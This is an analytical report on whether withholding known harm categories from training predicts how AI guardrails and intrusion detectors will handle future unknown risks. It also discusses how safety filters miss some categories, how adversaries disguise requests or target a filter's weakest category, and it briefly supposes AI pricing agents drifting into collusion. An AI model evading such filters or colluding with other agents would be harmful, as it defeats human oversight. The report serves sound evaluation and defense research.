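# Held-out category splits as a proxy for future unknown risks

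## What a held-out category split is and what it is meant to predict

A held-out category split tests a classifier on categories that were missing from its training data. A developer removes every example of one or more categories from a dataset with category labels, trains the classifier on the rest, and then measures how it handles the removed categories. Developers of AI safety filters, network intrusion detectors and image-recognition systems all use the method. In safety work, the score often serves as a forecast. The reasoning is that a filter that can detect fraud without having been trained on it will probably also detect some harms that nobody has named yet. The reliability of that forecast is disputed.

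### Detectors, taxonomies and splits

A threat detector decides whether an input belongs to a class that somebody wants to stop. In a computer network, the inputs are traffic and the class is attacks. A guardrail is a threat detector for an AI system. It is a separate model that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe, so that the surrounding software can block it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the traditional way to build one. Staff collect thousands of examples, label them under a written policy, and train a classifier on the labels. The classifier isn't given the policy, so it has to infer what counts as unsafe from what the unsafe examples have in common. New kinds of harm are therefore a concern, because no training example shows how to label them.

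A taxonomy is the list of categories that a dataset or policy uses. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) sorts the harmful prompts in its WildGuardMix dataset into 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and copyright violations, plus a remainder for other harms. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 broad categories divided into 28 narrow ones. People decide where each category begins and ends, and a test that withholds a category depends on those decisions. For example, the ProGuard taxonomy has "fraud and scams" under malicious deception and "financial fraud" under financial crime, so a developer who withheld all of financial crime would still train on a good deal of fraud.

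In a random split, the developer shuffles the examples and divides them into training and test sets, so every category appears in both. The same is true of the published split of WildGuardMix. It has 1,771 copyright prompts for training and 31 for testing, and a good score on those 31 means that a guardrail can recognise new examples of a familiar harm. A held-out category split removes all 1,771 copyright prompts from training and still tests on the 31. Leave-one-category-out repeats this for each category in turn, with a new training run each time. Training on one dataset and testing on another is different because the source and style of the prompts change, while most of the categories may stay the same.

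### How the scores work

Four measures come up constantly. Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the detector flags by mistake. F1 combines recall (R) and precision (P) into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything when most items are safe.

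In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small guardrail called LEG and tested one version on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts of which fewer than 7% are unsafe. Recall was 89.5% and precision was 54.09%, for an F1 of 67.43. At those rates, if 1,000 prompts included 70 unsafe ones, the guardrail would catch about 63 of the 70 and raise about 53 false alarms. With 930 safe prompts, the false positive rate would be under 6%, even though nearly half of all alarms would be wrong. Islam and Surdeanu also raised F1 to 75 without retraining by adjusting how confident the model had to be before it flagged a prompt.

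### What "unseen" can mean

Work on guardrails uses the word "unseen" for several easily confused conditions. In a held-out category split, an unseen category is one whose examples the developer deleted from the training data.

Newer guardrails complicate this because they take a policy as input at run time. For example, an operator gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models a written policy along with the content to judge. A category can then be missing from the policy but common in the training data. Yu and colleagues test ProGuard this way. They delete a random half of the categories from the taxonomy in the model's instructions, present unsafe content, and ask whether it fits any category still on the list. Across seven test sets, the larger ProGuard model reached an F1 between 57 and 68, compared with 32 to 57 for GPT-4o-mini and 15 to 43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both tended to assign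 the content to one of the remaining categories. But ProGuard's training removed a new set of categories for each example, so the model had trained on content from the whole taxonomy. The test therefore measures whether a model can tell that content fits none of the listed categories, which is a useful skill but a different one from recognising a harm that was absent from training.

Other studies test guardrails on wholly new policies. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DynaBench from rules that a business might set for its chatbot, such as a ban on offering discounts, with no rule appearing in both training and test. LlamaGuard3, a guardrail built around a fixed taxonomy, scored an F1 of 13.1, while GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1 and their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.1. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) reported 71.82% accuracy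 on the same benchmark with a model half that size, though accuracy and F1 are not directly comparable. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains under one policy and tests under others that define their categories differently. In all of this work, somebody has already written down what the guardrail should look for, which nobody has done for a future unknown risk.

An evaluation can also mix these conditions. *SafeVision* (2025) tests its model on eight image categories that were not in its training dataset, including gambling and cults, but the model receives a policy for them and four worked examples in text.

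| Test | Examples of the category in training? | Category described in text the model reads? |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and Surdeanu | No | No policy text at all |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| *SafeVision* | No | Yes, with four demonstrations |
| Hoover and colleagues | No | Yes |
| A future unknown risk | None labelled as such | No |

Only the plain held-out category split resembles a future unknown risk in both columns.

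### From a withheld category to a future threat

The test is meant to predict how a system will handle new categories. The withheld category, such as fraud, goes back into the training data before the product ships. Performance on a withheld known category is taken to predict performance on new categories in general, which is then taken to predict performance against a real threat in the world.

Let R(k) denote the recall on category k of a system trained without k. A developer measures R(k) for a few known categories and takes the average as the expected recall on any new category. This assumes that the known and new categories are exchangeable, meaning that they are like draws from a single pool and it makes no difference which ones people named first. It also assumes that the withheld category was truly absent from training and that the developer's choice of what to withhold did not bias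 the average.

The assumption is about categories, so the relevant sample size is the number of categories withheld. Testing on ten thousand fraud prompts gives a very precise estimate of recall on fraud but leaves recall on the next category about as uncertain as before. The test is also slightly biased towards underestimating the shipped product's recall, because that product trains on every known category and so has somewhat more to generalise from than the tested version.

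Predicting performance on an actual future threat requires more assumptions than predicting performance on new categories in general. The threat must come from the same pool as the known categories, and everything else about the input must stay the same, including who writes it, in what style, and whether they are trying to get past the filter. A withheld category shares a great deal with the categories left in the dataset. For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write the direct harmful prompts in every category from one instruction template, so a guardrail could do well on a withheld category partly because it had learned the style of those prompts.

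A model's score can drop sharply when its training and test data come from different sources, even if no category was deliberately held out. The largest LEG model scored an F1 of 78.6 on ToxicChat after training on ToxicChat, and 61.7 on the same test after training on WildGuardMix. The datasets differ in how they were labelled as well as in their users, so the 17-point gap does not measure style alone. A held-out category split within one dataset does not capture any of this error.

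### The LEG experiment

Islam and Surdeanu used a held-out category split to test LEG, a model that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind the label. They appear to have used the version with 86 million parameters, since the fully trained scores in this experiment match that version's. It starts from DeBERTa-v3, a language model whose pretraining may already have covered the withheld subjects.

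Islam and Surdeanu picked four WildGuardMix categories at random: copyright violations, false or misleading information, fraud and assistance with illegal activities, and violence and physical harm. About 11,000 training prompts carry those labels, according to counts from Rao and colleagues. They removed all four categories at once, trained LEG on what remained, and compared it with a LEG trained on everything. Both versions only had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", so neither needed to name the category.

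Before reading the results one has to settle what the numbers are. Islam and Surdeanu call the copyright figure "accuracy" in their text and F1 in their table. Accuracy cannot be right if they scored the 31 copyright prompts in the published test set, because 19 correct answers would give 61.3% and 20 would give 64.5%, and nothing gives the reported 62.2%. F1 does fit, provided every scored prompt was unsafe. In that case false alarms are impossible, precision is 1, and the formula reduces to F1 = 2R / (1 + R), which rearranges to

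R = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 62.2 then means a recall of 45%, or 14 of 31 prompts, and an F1 of 87.3 means 77%, or 24 of 31. The same conversion also gives whole numbers of prompts for the other three categories, and for all 14 category scores that Islam and Surdeanu list for the fully trained model. (They mention 16 categories in one place and 14 in another; 14 matches the dataset's 13 plus "other harms".) Rao and colleagues also count benign prompts in a row separate from the harm categories. This report therefore treats the scores as F1 and calculates the counts from them.

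| Category | F1, full training | F1, category withheld | Caught, full training | Caught, category withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

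For three of the categories, withholding made no meaningful difference. The two versions of LEG each caught 131 of the 144 prompts in those categories. These results support Islam and Surdeanu's conclusion that the model learns general signals of unsafe intent and does not depend on memorised vocabulary. When copyright was withheld, however, the number of copyright prompts that got through rose from 7 to 17, more than half of the total. Islam and Surdeanu describe the copyright F1 score as still reasonable for a category the model had never seen, but the number of missed prompts makes that harder to accept.

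Copyright may have stood out because the other three categories had close relatives left in the training data. Cyberattacks and "encouraging unethical or unsafe actions" overlap with fraud, and a separate category for material harm caused by misinformation stayed in the training data when false information was removed. The taxonomy places copyright beside two categories about leaking private information, which do not resemble it much. A request to reproduce a novel also contains few alarming words. Even with full training, LEG was far worse at highlighting the offending words in copyright prompts (an F1 of 47.7) than in any other category (67.6 or higher).

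Another possible reason is that the model learned that copyright is a harmless subject. Rao and colleagues deliberately included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about writing a sequel to a favourite book for a creative writing class. Islam and Surdeanu describe the risk categories as labels on unsafe prompts, so removing a category probably left its harmless lookalikes in place. If so, the model saw copyright during training only in examples marked safe.

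Islam and Surdeanu give no false positive rate for the version of LEG trained with four categories withheld. When trained on all of WildGuardMix, LEG wrongly flags 5.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that includes innocent questions with violent-sounding words. A model that flagged everything would score 100 in every row of the table above. This is probably not what happened, since removing thousands of unsafe examples should make a model more likely to answer "safe", and the copyright result also suggests this. But the recall figures alone can't rule it out.

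These recall scores are imprecise forecasts. With 31 prompts, a 95% confidence interval for copyright recall runs from about 29% to 62%. The scores also match whole numbers of prompts, which suggests that each comes from a single training run, whereas the paper's main results average three. Differences between categories add more uncertainty. Recall on the four withheld categories was 45%, 98%, 80% and 100%, which averages 81%. If these four are a random sample from the pool that future categories will come from, a standard 95% interval for the pool's average runs from roughly 40% to 100%, and recall on any single new category could be lower still. Withholding each of the 14 categories in turn would have narrowed that range, but would have required 14 training runs on a very small model.

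## The view that withholding known categories is a valid rehearsal

Nobody can collect examples of a threat that does not exist yet, so any test of how a detector will handle new threats has to use a substitute. Defenders of held-out category splits argue that a known category, kept out of training, is the best one available. Most of the evidence for this view comes from network security, where researchers have used the method for years to study "zero-day" attacks. Strictly, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw that defenders have not discovered, but these researchers usually use the term for any type of attack missing from the training data.

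### What other tests leave out

A random split contains no new categories, so a good score on it doesn't measure how well a detector handles them. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of labelled network traffic, and set each one to flag about 1% of harmless traffic. On a random split, they caught between 99.9% and 100% of attacks. Zaro then withheld each of six attack families in turn. Average recall on the withheld family was 76.2% for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), 40.2% for XGBoost (another model built from decision trees), and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks. The random split alone would not have shown a developer that one detector catches about three times as many unfamiliar attacks as another.

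Some researchers instead make artificial "new" attacks by altering known ones. Zaro had planned to do this, and added the withheld families only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like real novelty, which they did not. When the alterations at most roughly doubled a typical measurement, the detectors caught at least 90.9% of the altered attacks, 24 to 72 percentage points more than they caught from withheld families, depending on the detector. Zaro describes withholding a family as "a controlled proxy for zero-day attacks", because the network and the measurements stay the same and only the family's presence in training changes.

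These results establish that a held-out category split is a harder test than the other two, but difficulty alone is not a reason to trust the score it produces.

Another reason is that harmful inputs may share features across categories. Islam and Surdeanu explained LEG's results this way, and the same would hold for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around an AI model's safeguards) if new ones mostly recombine elements of old ones. For example, a denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with traffic, and a distributed one does so from many machines at once. All four of Zaro's detectors caught every distributed attack when that family was withheld, probably because ordinary denial-of-service attacks were still in the training data. But when ordinary denial-of-service attacks were withheld, the tree-based models caught about 98% of them and the neural networks about 4%. So even when two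 categories share a signal, some models may not learn to use it.

### The sampling argument

In the statistical case for this view, each category is one unit. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to decide what kind of unit will be new when the model is in use, and to withhold whole units of that kind.

Let C₁, …, C_K be the known categories and C_{K+1} the next one to appear. Write r(C; T) for the recall on category C of a system trained on the set of categories T. The leave-one-category-out average is

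A = (1/K) × the sum over k = 1, …, K of r(C_k; all known categories except C_k)

The categories are exchangeable if swapping any two of them in the list C₁, …, C_{K+1} leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes what can come next.

Now take one term of the sum and swap C_k with C_{K+1}. Neither category is in that term's training set, so the training set stays as it was, and exchangeability gives

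E[r(C_k; all known except C_k)] = E[r(C_{K+1}; all known except C_k)]

The right-hand side is the expected recall on the next category after training on K − 1 known ones. Call it ρ(K − 1). It is the same for every k, so the average of all K terms has the same expectation:

E[A] = ρ(K − 1)

The test is therefore biased against the finished product, which trains on all K categories, by ρ(K) − ρ(K − 1). This bias is probably small when K is large. A developer can get a rough idea of its size by withholding two categories at a time and seeing how much further recall falls. The LEG experiment withheld four of 14 categories at once, so it estimated ρ(10) rather than ρ(14), the quantity of interest.

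Under this derivation, each category counts once in the average, however many examples it has. In Zaro's experiment, weighting the categories by their number of test examples would have raised XGBoost's average from 40.2% to 70.0%, because the largest categories were the easiest to catch. Recall also depends on chance in training, so one run per category may not be enough. Zaro repeated the experiment five times with different random samples of the data. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of withheld port scans (probes for open entry points on a machine) in two of the runs, and 23% to 26% in the other three.

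The argument gives an expected value, but its margin of error is hard to estimate. The K training runs share most of their data, so their scores are not independent and the usual standard error formula can be misleading. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) cites a proof by Nadeau and Bengio that, for ordinary repeated random splits, no formula built from sums or squares of the losses gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in general. It then examines the same problem for tests that withhold whole sources of data.

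### The method in network security

*From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) gives perhaps the clearest statement of the procedure. In its leave-one-category-out design, each training set includes harmless traffic but omits one attack class, and each test set includes every attack class. The detector only had to label traffic as harmless or malicious. The score, called the zero-day detection rate, is recall on the withheld class.

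They used UNSW-NB15, a dataset of about 2.5 million traffic records with nine attack classes, all generated on a test network. They also used a version that describes the same traffic with a different set of 43 measurements, in the NetFlow format. They deleted network addresses, port numbers and timestamps from both so that a model could not learn which machines the attacks came from, and trained a random forest and a small neural network. The percentages below are recall on each class when it was withheld.

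| Withheld class | Random forest, original data | Neural network, original data | Random forest, NetFlow | Neural network, NetFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 94.4 | 90.3 | 59.3 | 81.5 |
| Fuzzers | 14.8 | 20.1 | 51.3 | 76.2 |
| Generic | 59.1 | 95.9 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Reconnaissance | 89.1 | 91.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Denial of service | 96.9 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 90.7 |
| Analysis | 81.4 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
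| Backdoor | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.3 |
| Shellcode | 90.8 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Worms | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 80.7 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 92.4 |

The detectors raised false alarms on less than 1% of harmless traffic, so they were not getting these scores by flagging everything. If we treat the averages as forecasts, recall on the next attack class would be 81% to 92%. Sarhan and colleagues were somewhat surprised to conclude that such detectors can protect organisations against most zero-day attacks to a significant extent.

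The failures were large, though. Most Fuzzers attacks, which bombard a system with random data in search of weaknesses, went undetected on the original data. Recall on that class was about 70 points lower than when it was in the training set. The random forest caught every Generic attack after training on that class but only 59% without it. Converting the same traffic to NetFlow also changed which classes were hard to detect. It raised the random forest's recall on Fuzzers from 15% to 51% and lowered its recall on Exploits from 94% to 59%. A score on a withheld category therefore depends on the whole system, including its choice of measurements, and is weak evidence of how detectable the category is in itself.

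Sarhan and colleagues tried to explain the differences in recall by measuring how much each withheld class differed from the others. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of "moving" needed to turn one distribution into another, and averaged it over all the measurements. Most classes had a distance of about 0.2 and high recall. On the NetFlow data, Fuzzers (0.9) and Exploits (1.0) had much larger distances and the lowest recall.

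The original data fit less well than their conclusion suggests. Generic had the largest distance, at 1.0, yet the neural network caught 96% of it. Exploits and Fuzzers both had distances of about 0.5, but the random forest caught 94% of one and 15% of the other. This may be partly because they compared the training set with a test set containing every class, so a class with many examples produces a larger distance than a small class that is just as unusual. Calculating the distance to a threat also requires already having examples of it.

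This work is now five years old, but the protocol is still in use. Abdullah, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Hybrid Framework for Principal Component Analysis–Extreme Gradient Boosting*, withheld attack classes from UNSW-NB15 one at a time to test a detector that combines XGBoost with a model of normal traffic. Recall averaged 82% across the seven classes they reported, and fuzzers again had the lowest score, at 25%. A different model scored lowest on the same class four years later, which is some evidence that the test measures something stable. The average is less reliable than it looks, because two of the seven scores, both 100%, come from one backdoor record and five worm records.

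Other recent studies withhold a fixed group of categories. *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026) kept three attack types out of a detector's initial training "to approximate zero-day conditions". *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2025) withheld the four rarest attack types in UNSW-NB15. The proof above does not cover these designs unless the withheld group is representative of the rest.

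### Choosing between detectors

Choosing between two detectors requires weaker assumptions than predicting their scores on new threats. Suppose real new threats are harder than withheld categories, and both detectors score 20 points lower on them. Both forecasts are then wrong, but the ranking stays the same. It changes only if the better detector loses more points than the other and the difference is larger than its original lead. Researchers who build models for unfamiliar data sources already use the method this way. According to *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024), earlier work withheld each source in turn and picked the algorithm with the lowest average error.

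*Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of this kind in network security. The researchers took 11 public datasets, released between 2009 and 2020, and removed one attack category at a time to produce 58 reduced training sets. They trained 47 algorithms on all of these and on the 11 complete sets, which took about six weeks of continuous computing. The supervised algorithms learned from examples labelled as attacks or normal traffic, while the unsupervised ones ignored the labels and looked for unusual traffic.

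Every supervised algorithm caught at most 40% of unknown attacks on average, while every unsupervised one caught at least 50%. XGBoost had the best overall accuracy, at 94.8%, but caught only 38% of unknown attacks. The best unsupervised method, an ensemble of FastABOD detectors, had an accuracy of 90.8% and caught 65%. Once unknown attacks made up more than about 10% of the test set, the ensemble usually did better overall than XGBoost. A random split would have ranked XGBoost first and hidden this trade-off.

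Zaro's later results complicate the ranking. Zaro also tested two unsupervised detectors, trained only on harmless traffic, at the same 1% false positive rate as the four supervised models. They caught 10.5% and 4.6% of withheld attacks on average, less than any of the supervised models. The better of the two was an isolation forest, a method that caught about 55% of unknown attacks in the study by Zoppi and colleagues. The datasets and training procedures differ, but the studies' different handling of false alarms probably explains much of the disagreement. Zoppi and colleagues tuned each algorithm for its best overall balance of errors rather than to a shared false positive rate, and they note that unsupervised methods tend to raise more false alarms. A ranking on withheld categories is hard to interpret unless every detector is held to the same false positive rate.

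### A condition for transfer between attack types

Exchangeability leads to a statement about averages. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked when robustness to a known attack guarantees robustness to a broader, unknown one. They studied attackers who slightly alter images to make image classifiers err. The known attack S is a set of permitted alterations, and the unknown attack T permits all of those and more.

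Their answer depends on how much the model's internal features move under attack. Let h be the part of the model that turns an image into features. The variation V(h, S) is the greatest distance between the features of any two versions of an image that S permits, averaged over images. If L_S and L_T are the model's expected losses under the worst alterations in S and T, then

L_T − L_S ≤ c × V(h, T)

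where c is a constant that depends on how sharply the classifier and the loss respond to changes in the features. A developer can't measure V(h, T), because T is unknown. Dai and colleagues therefore add a condition. There must be an increasing function s, falling to zero as its input does, such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor the model might learn. They call it an expansion function. If it exists, making the features steady under the known attack also limits the damage from the unknown one.

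Such a function linking V(h, S) to V(h, T) does not always exist. If S permits no alterations, V(h, S) is zero for every model, even when V(h, T) is large. Dai and colleagues proved that a function exists for certain linear models and common kinds of pixel-level alteration. For neural networks, they could only report that measurements on several hundred saved models looked consistent with such a function. They also warn that the bounds can be loose.

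Their experiments show how much a model's accuracy can depend on which attacks are paired. One model, trained against small pixel changes, classified 66.7% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy was 66.5% when the attacker could also recolour the images, but 0.8% when the attacker could instead add slight warping to the pixel changes. Training the model to keep its features steady raised accuracy under the pixel and warping attack to 34.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three points.

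The theorem applies to held-out categories only by analogy, because a new kind of harm is not a larger set of alterations to an old one. The expansion function also depends on the target attack, T, so nobody can confirm that the function exists for an attack nobody has described. Exchangeability can't be confirmed either, since a developer can compare known categories with each other but not with future ones.

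### What the view has to assume

For the leave-one-category-out average to be a sound forecast of recall on a future unknown risk, all of the following must hold.

1. The next category is exchangeable with the known ones. New threats may vary as much as old ones do, but they cannot be systematically subtler, stranger or better disguised.
2. The system had no contact with the withheld category by any route. A random forest trained from scratch on network records meets this condition if the labels are right. A guardrail built on a pretrained language model may not.
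3. The developer withheld every category in turn, or picked at random, and did not use the same scores to choose the model. As Baygin and colleagues point out, a score that guides the choice of a model has become part of its development.
4. Everything apart from the category stays the same after release, including the harmless inputs, the measurements and the alarm threshold. This is a demanding condition. When Zaro repeated the experiment on a second dataset with the same six family names, XGBoost's average recall on withheld families was 71%, compared with 40% on the first.
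5. Training on one category fewer makes little difference.

Even then, the forecast is for average recall across possible new categories. Predicting recall on the specific category that arrives would also require the category scores to be close together, but the random forest's scores on UNSW-NB15 ranged from 15% to 100%.

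## The view that a known category cannot stand for an unknown one

The sampling argument depends on known and future categories being exchangeable. Critics give four reasons to doubt that they are: someone has already noticed the withheld category, it comes from the same dataset as the training examples, it is new in only one respect, and nobody designed it to evade the detector.

### Somebody has already noticed the category

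In open-set recognition, a classifier must detect inputs from classes it never learned. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates "known unknown" classes, whose training examples the developer has marked as outside the classes of interest, from "unknown unknown" classes, which first appear at test time. Fraud is an unknown unknown for a guardrail trained without fraud examples, but not for the developer, who has a name for it, a definition and thousands of labelled examples.

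Selection could bias the held-out score, because people tend to name the harms they can recognise. If the features that make a harm obvious to people, such as alarming words or a clear victim, also make it easy for a classifier to detect, then recall will be higher on the categories in a taxonomy than on those still missing from it. More generally, known and unknown categories are not exchangeable if the harms people notice early are easier or harder to detect than the rest.

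A developer who withholds a known category, such as fraud, can also find its prompts in the training data and delete them. Nobody can do this for a harm that hasn't been identified yet, so any examples already in the data stay there. Annotators will usually have marked them safe, which trains the detector to classify that harm as safe. LEG's poor result on copyright may be a mild case of this, if harmless copyright prompts stayed in its training data after the unsafe ones were removed.

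The best reply is that every category on today's lists was once unnoticed. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls withholding known classes "open set simulation" and presents it as a way to estimate performance without samples from outside the known classes. It randomly divides a dataset into six parts, one familiar and one unfamiliar for each of training, validation and testing. A random draw removes the influence of the developer's preferences among known classes, but it can't remove the effect of the selection that made those classes known.

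A developer can address the labelling problem more easily by leaving examples of the held-out category in the training set and marking them safe, which imitates a harm that is already present but unrecognised. Deleting the examples still better imitates a harm that did not exist at the time of training.

The argument gives a reason to expect bias in held-out category tests, for both accidental harms and deliberate attacks, but it does not show how large the bias is. Some harms go unnoticed because they are subtle, but others go unnoticed only because they are rare, and a detector might catch those easily.

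### The category comes from the same dataset

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe three ways to build a test for anomaly detectors. Researchers can treat some classes of an existing dataset as anomalies, generate synthetic anomalies, or have experts label real ones. The first method, which they call "k-classes-out", is close to a held-out category split. They warn that its anomalies are semantically homogeneous and so may be a poor substitute for real ones. In a collection of clean photographs, for example, every withheld image is a clean photograph of some other object, so the test may never include a familiar object obscured by noise. They add that real anomalies may vary both more widely and more subtly than those in any of these datasets.

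One of their examples shows how a narrow test set can inflate a score. They compared nine detectors on photographs of wood, some with stains or holes. The best was a simple method that measures how far an image is from the training images. Its AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal item, was 94.7%. They then traced which pixels had produced the scores and found that the method was reacting to the vertical grain of the wood, not to the stain. When they made it less sensitive to the grain, the AUC fell to 87%, which they consider more realistic. The anomalies were real defects rather than withheld classes, so any fixed collection can have this problem.

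Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of averages in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*. They wrote a deliberately trivial detector that counts how many of an item's measurements fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training values. It ranked second of five methods across ADBench, a standard collection of datasets, and its performance was not statistically different from the others'. Yet it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, where each measurement looks ordinary on its own. Röchner and colleagues propose separate benchmarks for groups of applications that share a type of anomaly, a type of data and similar practical constraints. By that standard, one average over all withheld categories is the wrong summary, because a detector can score well on average while missing one type of anomaly completely.

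For guardrails, the shared source may be a bigger problem than the shared subject. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. A simple classifier, using features extracted from a language model's internal activity, identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a detector could label prompts from those 11 correctly just by recognising their source.

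Fomin then withheld whole datasets from training, one at a time. Recall was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, although Fomin classes both as harmful requests. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of request in each dataset, but a developer with only one of them would have reported that dataset's recall as the recall on "harmful requests". Recall on the category was 71.1% when Fomin withheld one dataset and kept the other in training, and 44.6% when Fomin withheld both.

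Defenders can answer that taking the known and held-out categories from the same dataset is a deliberate control. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, recommend withholding each class of one dataset in turn because this keeps the dataset's quirks largely constant. They argue that a detector should ignore differences in cameras or image compression and react to a new kind of object. The usual alternative was to train on one dataset and treat another as the anomaly, which rewards detectors for noticing differences between the datasets that should not matter. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that to score well on such tests, a detector had to accept dogs from one image collection and reject dogs from another. When they redesigned the tests to sort images by what they show instead of where they came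 from, existing methods did much worse.

This reply works well for detectors that flag the unfamiliar, but less well for guardrails. Ahmed and Courville's detector has to detect that the withheld class differs from its training data, and a common source makes that test harder by removing an irrelevant clue. A guardrail has to recognize that the withheld prompts resemble the unsafe prompts it trained on. If one team or one model wrote all the unsafe prompts, the common source adds an irrelevant clue and makes the test easier. This problem affects accidental harms as much as attacks, since neither will share the dataset's writing style.

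### The category is new in only one way

Researchers who study how AI agents cope with surprises already sort novelty into kinds. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, focused on novelty that violates an agent's assumptions about the world. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) sets out the programme's hierarchy of eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. For threat detectors, four broader kinds are enough to show the problem.

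| What is new | Example | How a developer could rehearse it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | A user asks how to make a drug that chemists have only just invented | Withhold one subject from training |
| Technique | A user asks for bomb-making instructions in a code made up for the purpose | Withhold one type of disguise across all subjects |
| Channel | Two shops' pricing agents, each harmless alone, settle into keeping prices high | Train on single prompts and test on records of agents interacting |
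| Standard of harm | A new law bans chatbots from giving children diet plans that were legal the day before | Change the policy after training and relabel the test set |

Splitting a guardrail taxonomy by category mainly varies the subject matter. Islam and Surdeanu, for example, changed the topics in LEG's training data but not the labels or the prompt format. In intrusion detection, by contrast, the categories are mostly techniques, so withholding one simulates the appearance of a new technique.

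A guardrail can miss a harm in a new channel even if it would recognise that harm elsewhere. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a small guardrail designed for prompts and responses. Its F1 was 85.2 on WildGuardMix prompts but 9.8 on ATBench, a set of records of AI agents working through long tasks. Two larger guardrails of the same type scored 7.3 and 8.3 on ATBench. The two benchmarks differ in their harms as well as their formats. However, when Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 cases from ordinary safety datasets as conversations and agent records and retrained the small guardrail on them, its ATBench score rose to 66.4. Those cases added little new subject matter, so the format probably caused much of the original failure.

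Rewriting known cases does not cover harms that exist only between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three ways multi-agent systems fail. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes how agents may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". In the pricing example, a guardrail that reads one message at a time might find nothing unsafe in any message. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) calls this "ignored novelty", meaning that something in the world or in the system's observations is new but the system's internal state does not register it. Pham and colleagues do not claim that their guardrail can handle failures that emerge among several agents.

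A changed standard is a different problem, because the right answer can change while the inputs stay the same. A classifier with fixed labels will keep giving the old answer, however well it generalises. Guardrails that take a written policy as input can adapt, but only after somebody writes the new rule.

Defenders can reply that this objection applies to withholding subjects, not to withholding in general. The last column of the table gives a rehearsal for each of the four kinds of novelty, and a developer could run them all. This is a fair answer for kinds of novelty that somebody has thought of, but it doesn't cover the others, so the problem of rehearsing only what people have already noticed remains.

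New channels and changed standards can arise without an adversary. For example, agents can drift into collusion without anyone intending it, and legislators can change the law. But new techniques for disguising a request come mostly from adversaries, since a user with nothing to hide has little reason to use a code.

### Nobody chose the category to beat the detector

Nobody aims an accidental harm at a detector's weak spot. Suppose new harms fall in category k with probability p(k), and the detector's recall there is R(k). Expected recall is then

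the sum over k of p(k) × R(k)

and the plain average of the scores is a reasonable forecast as long as the weak categories are not unusually common. An adversary gets to choose the probabilities. One who knows the scores, and doesn't mind which harm gets through, will put all the weight on the lowest, and expected recall drops to the minimum of R(k).

LEG's F1 scores on its four withheld categories average 87.5, with a low of 62.2 for copyright. Its recall averages 81% but is 45% for copyright, so an adversary who sent only copyright prompts would get about 55% of them past the filter, compared with 19% for one who chose among the four categories at random.

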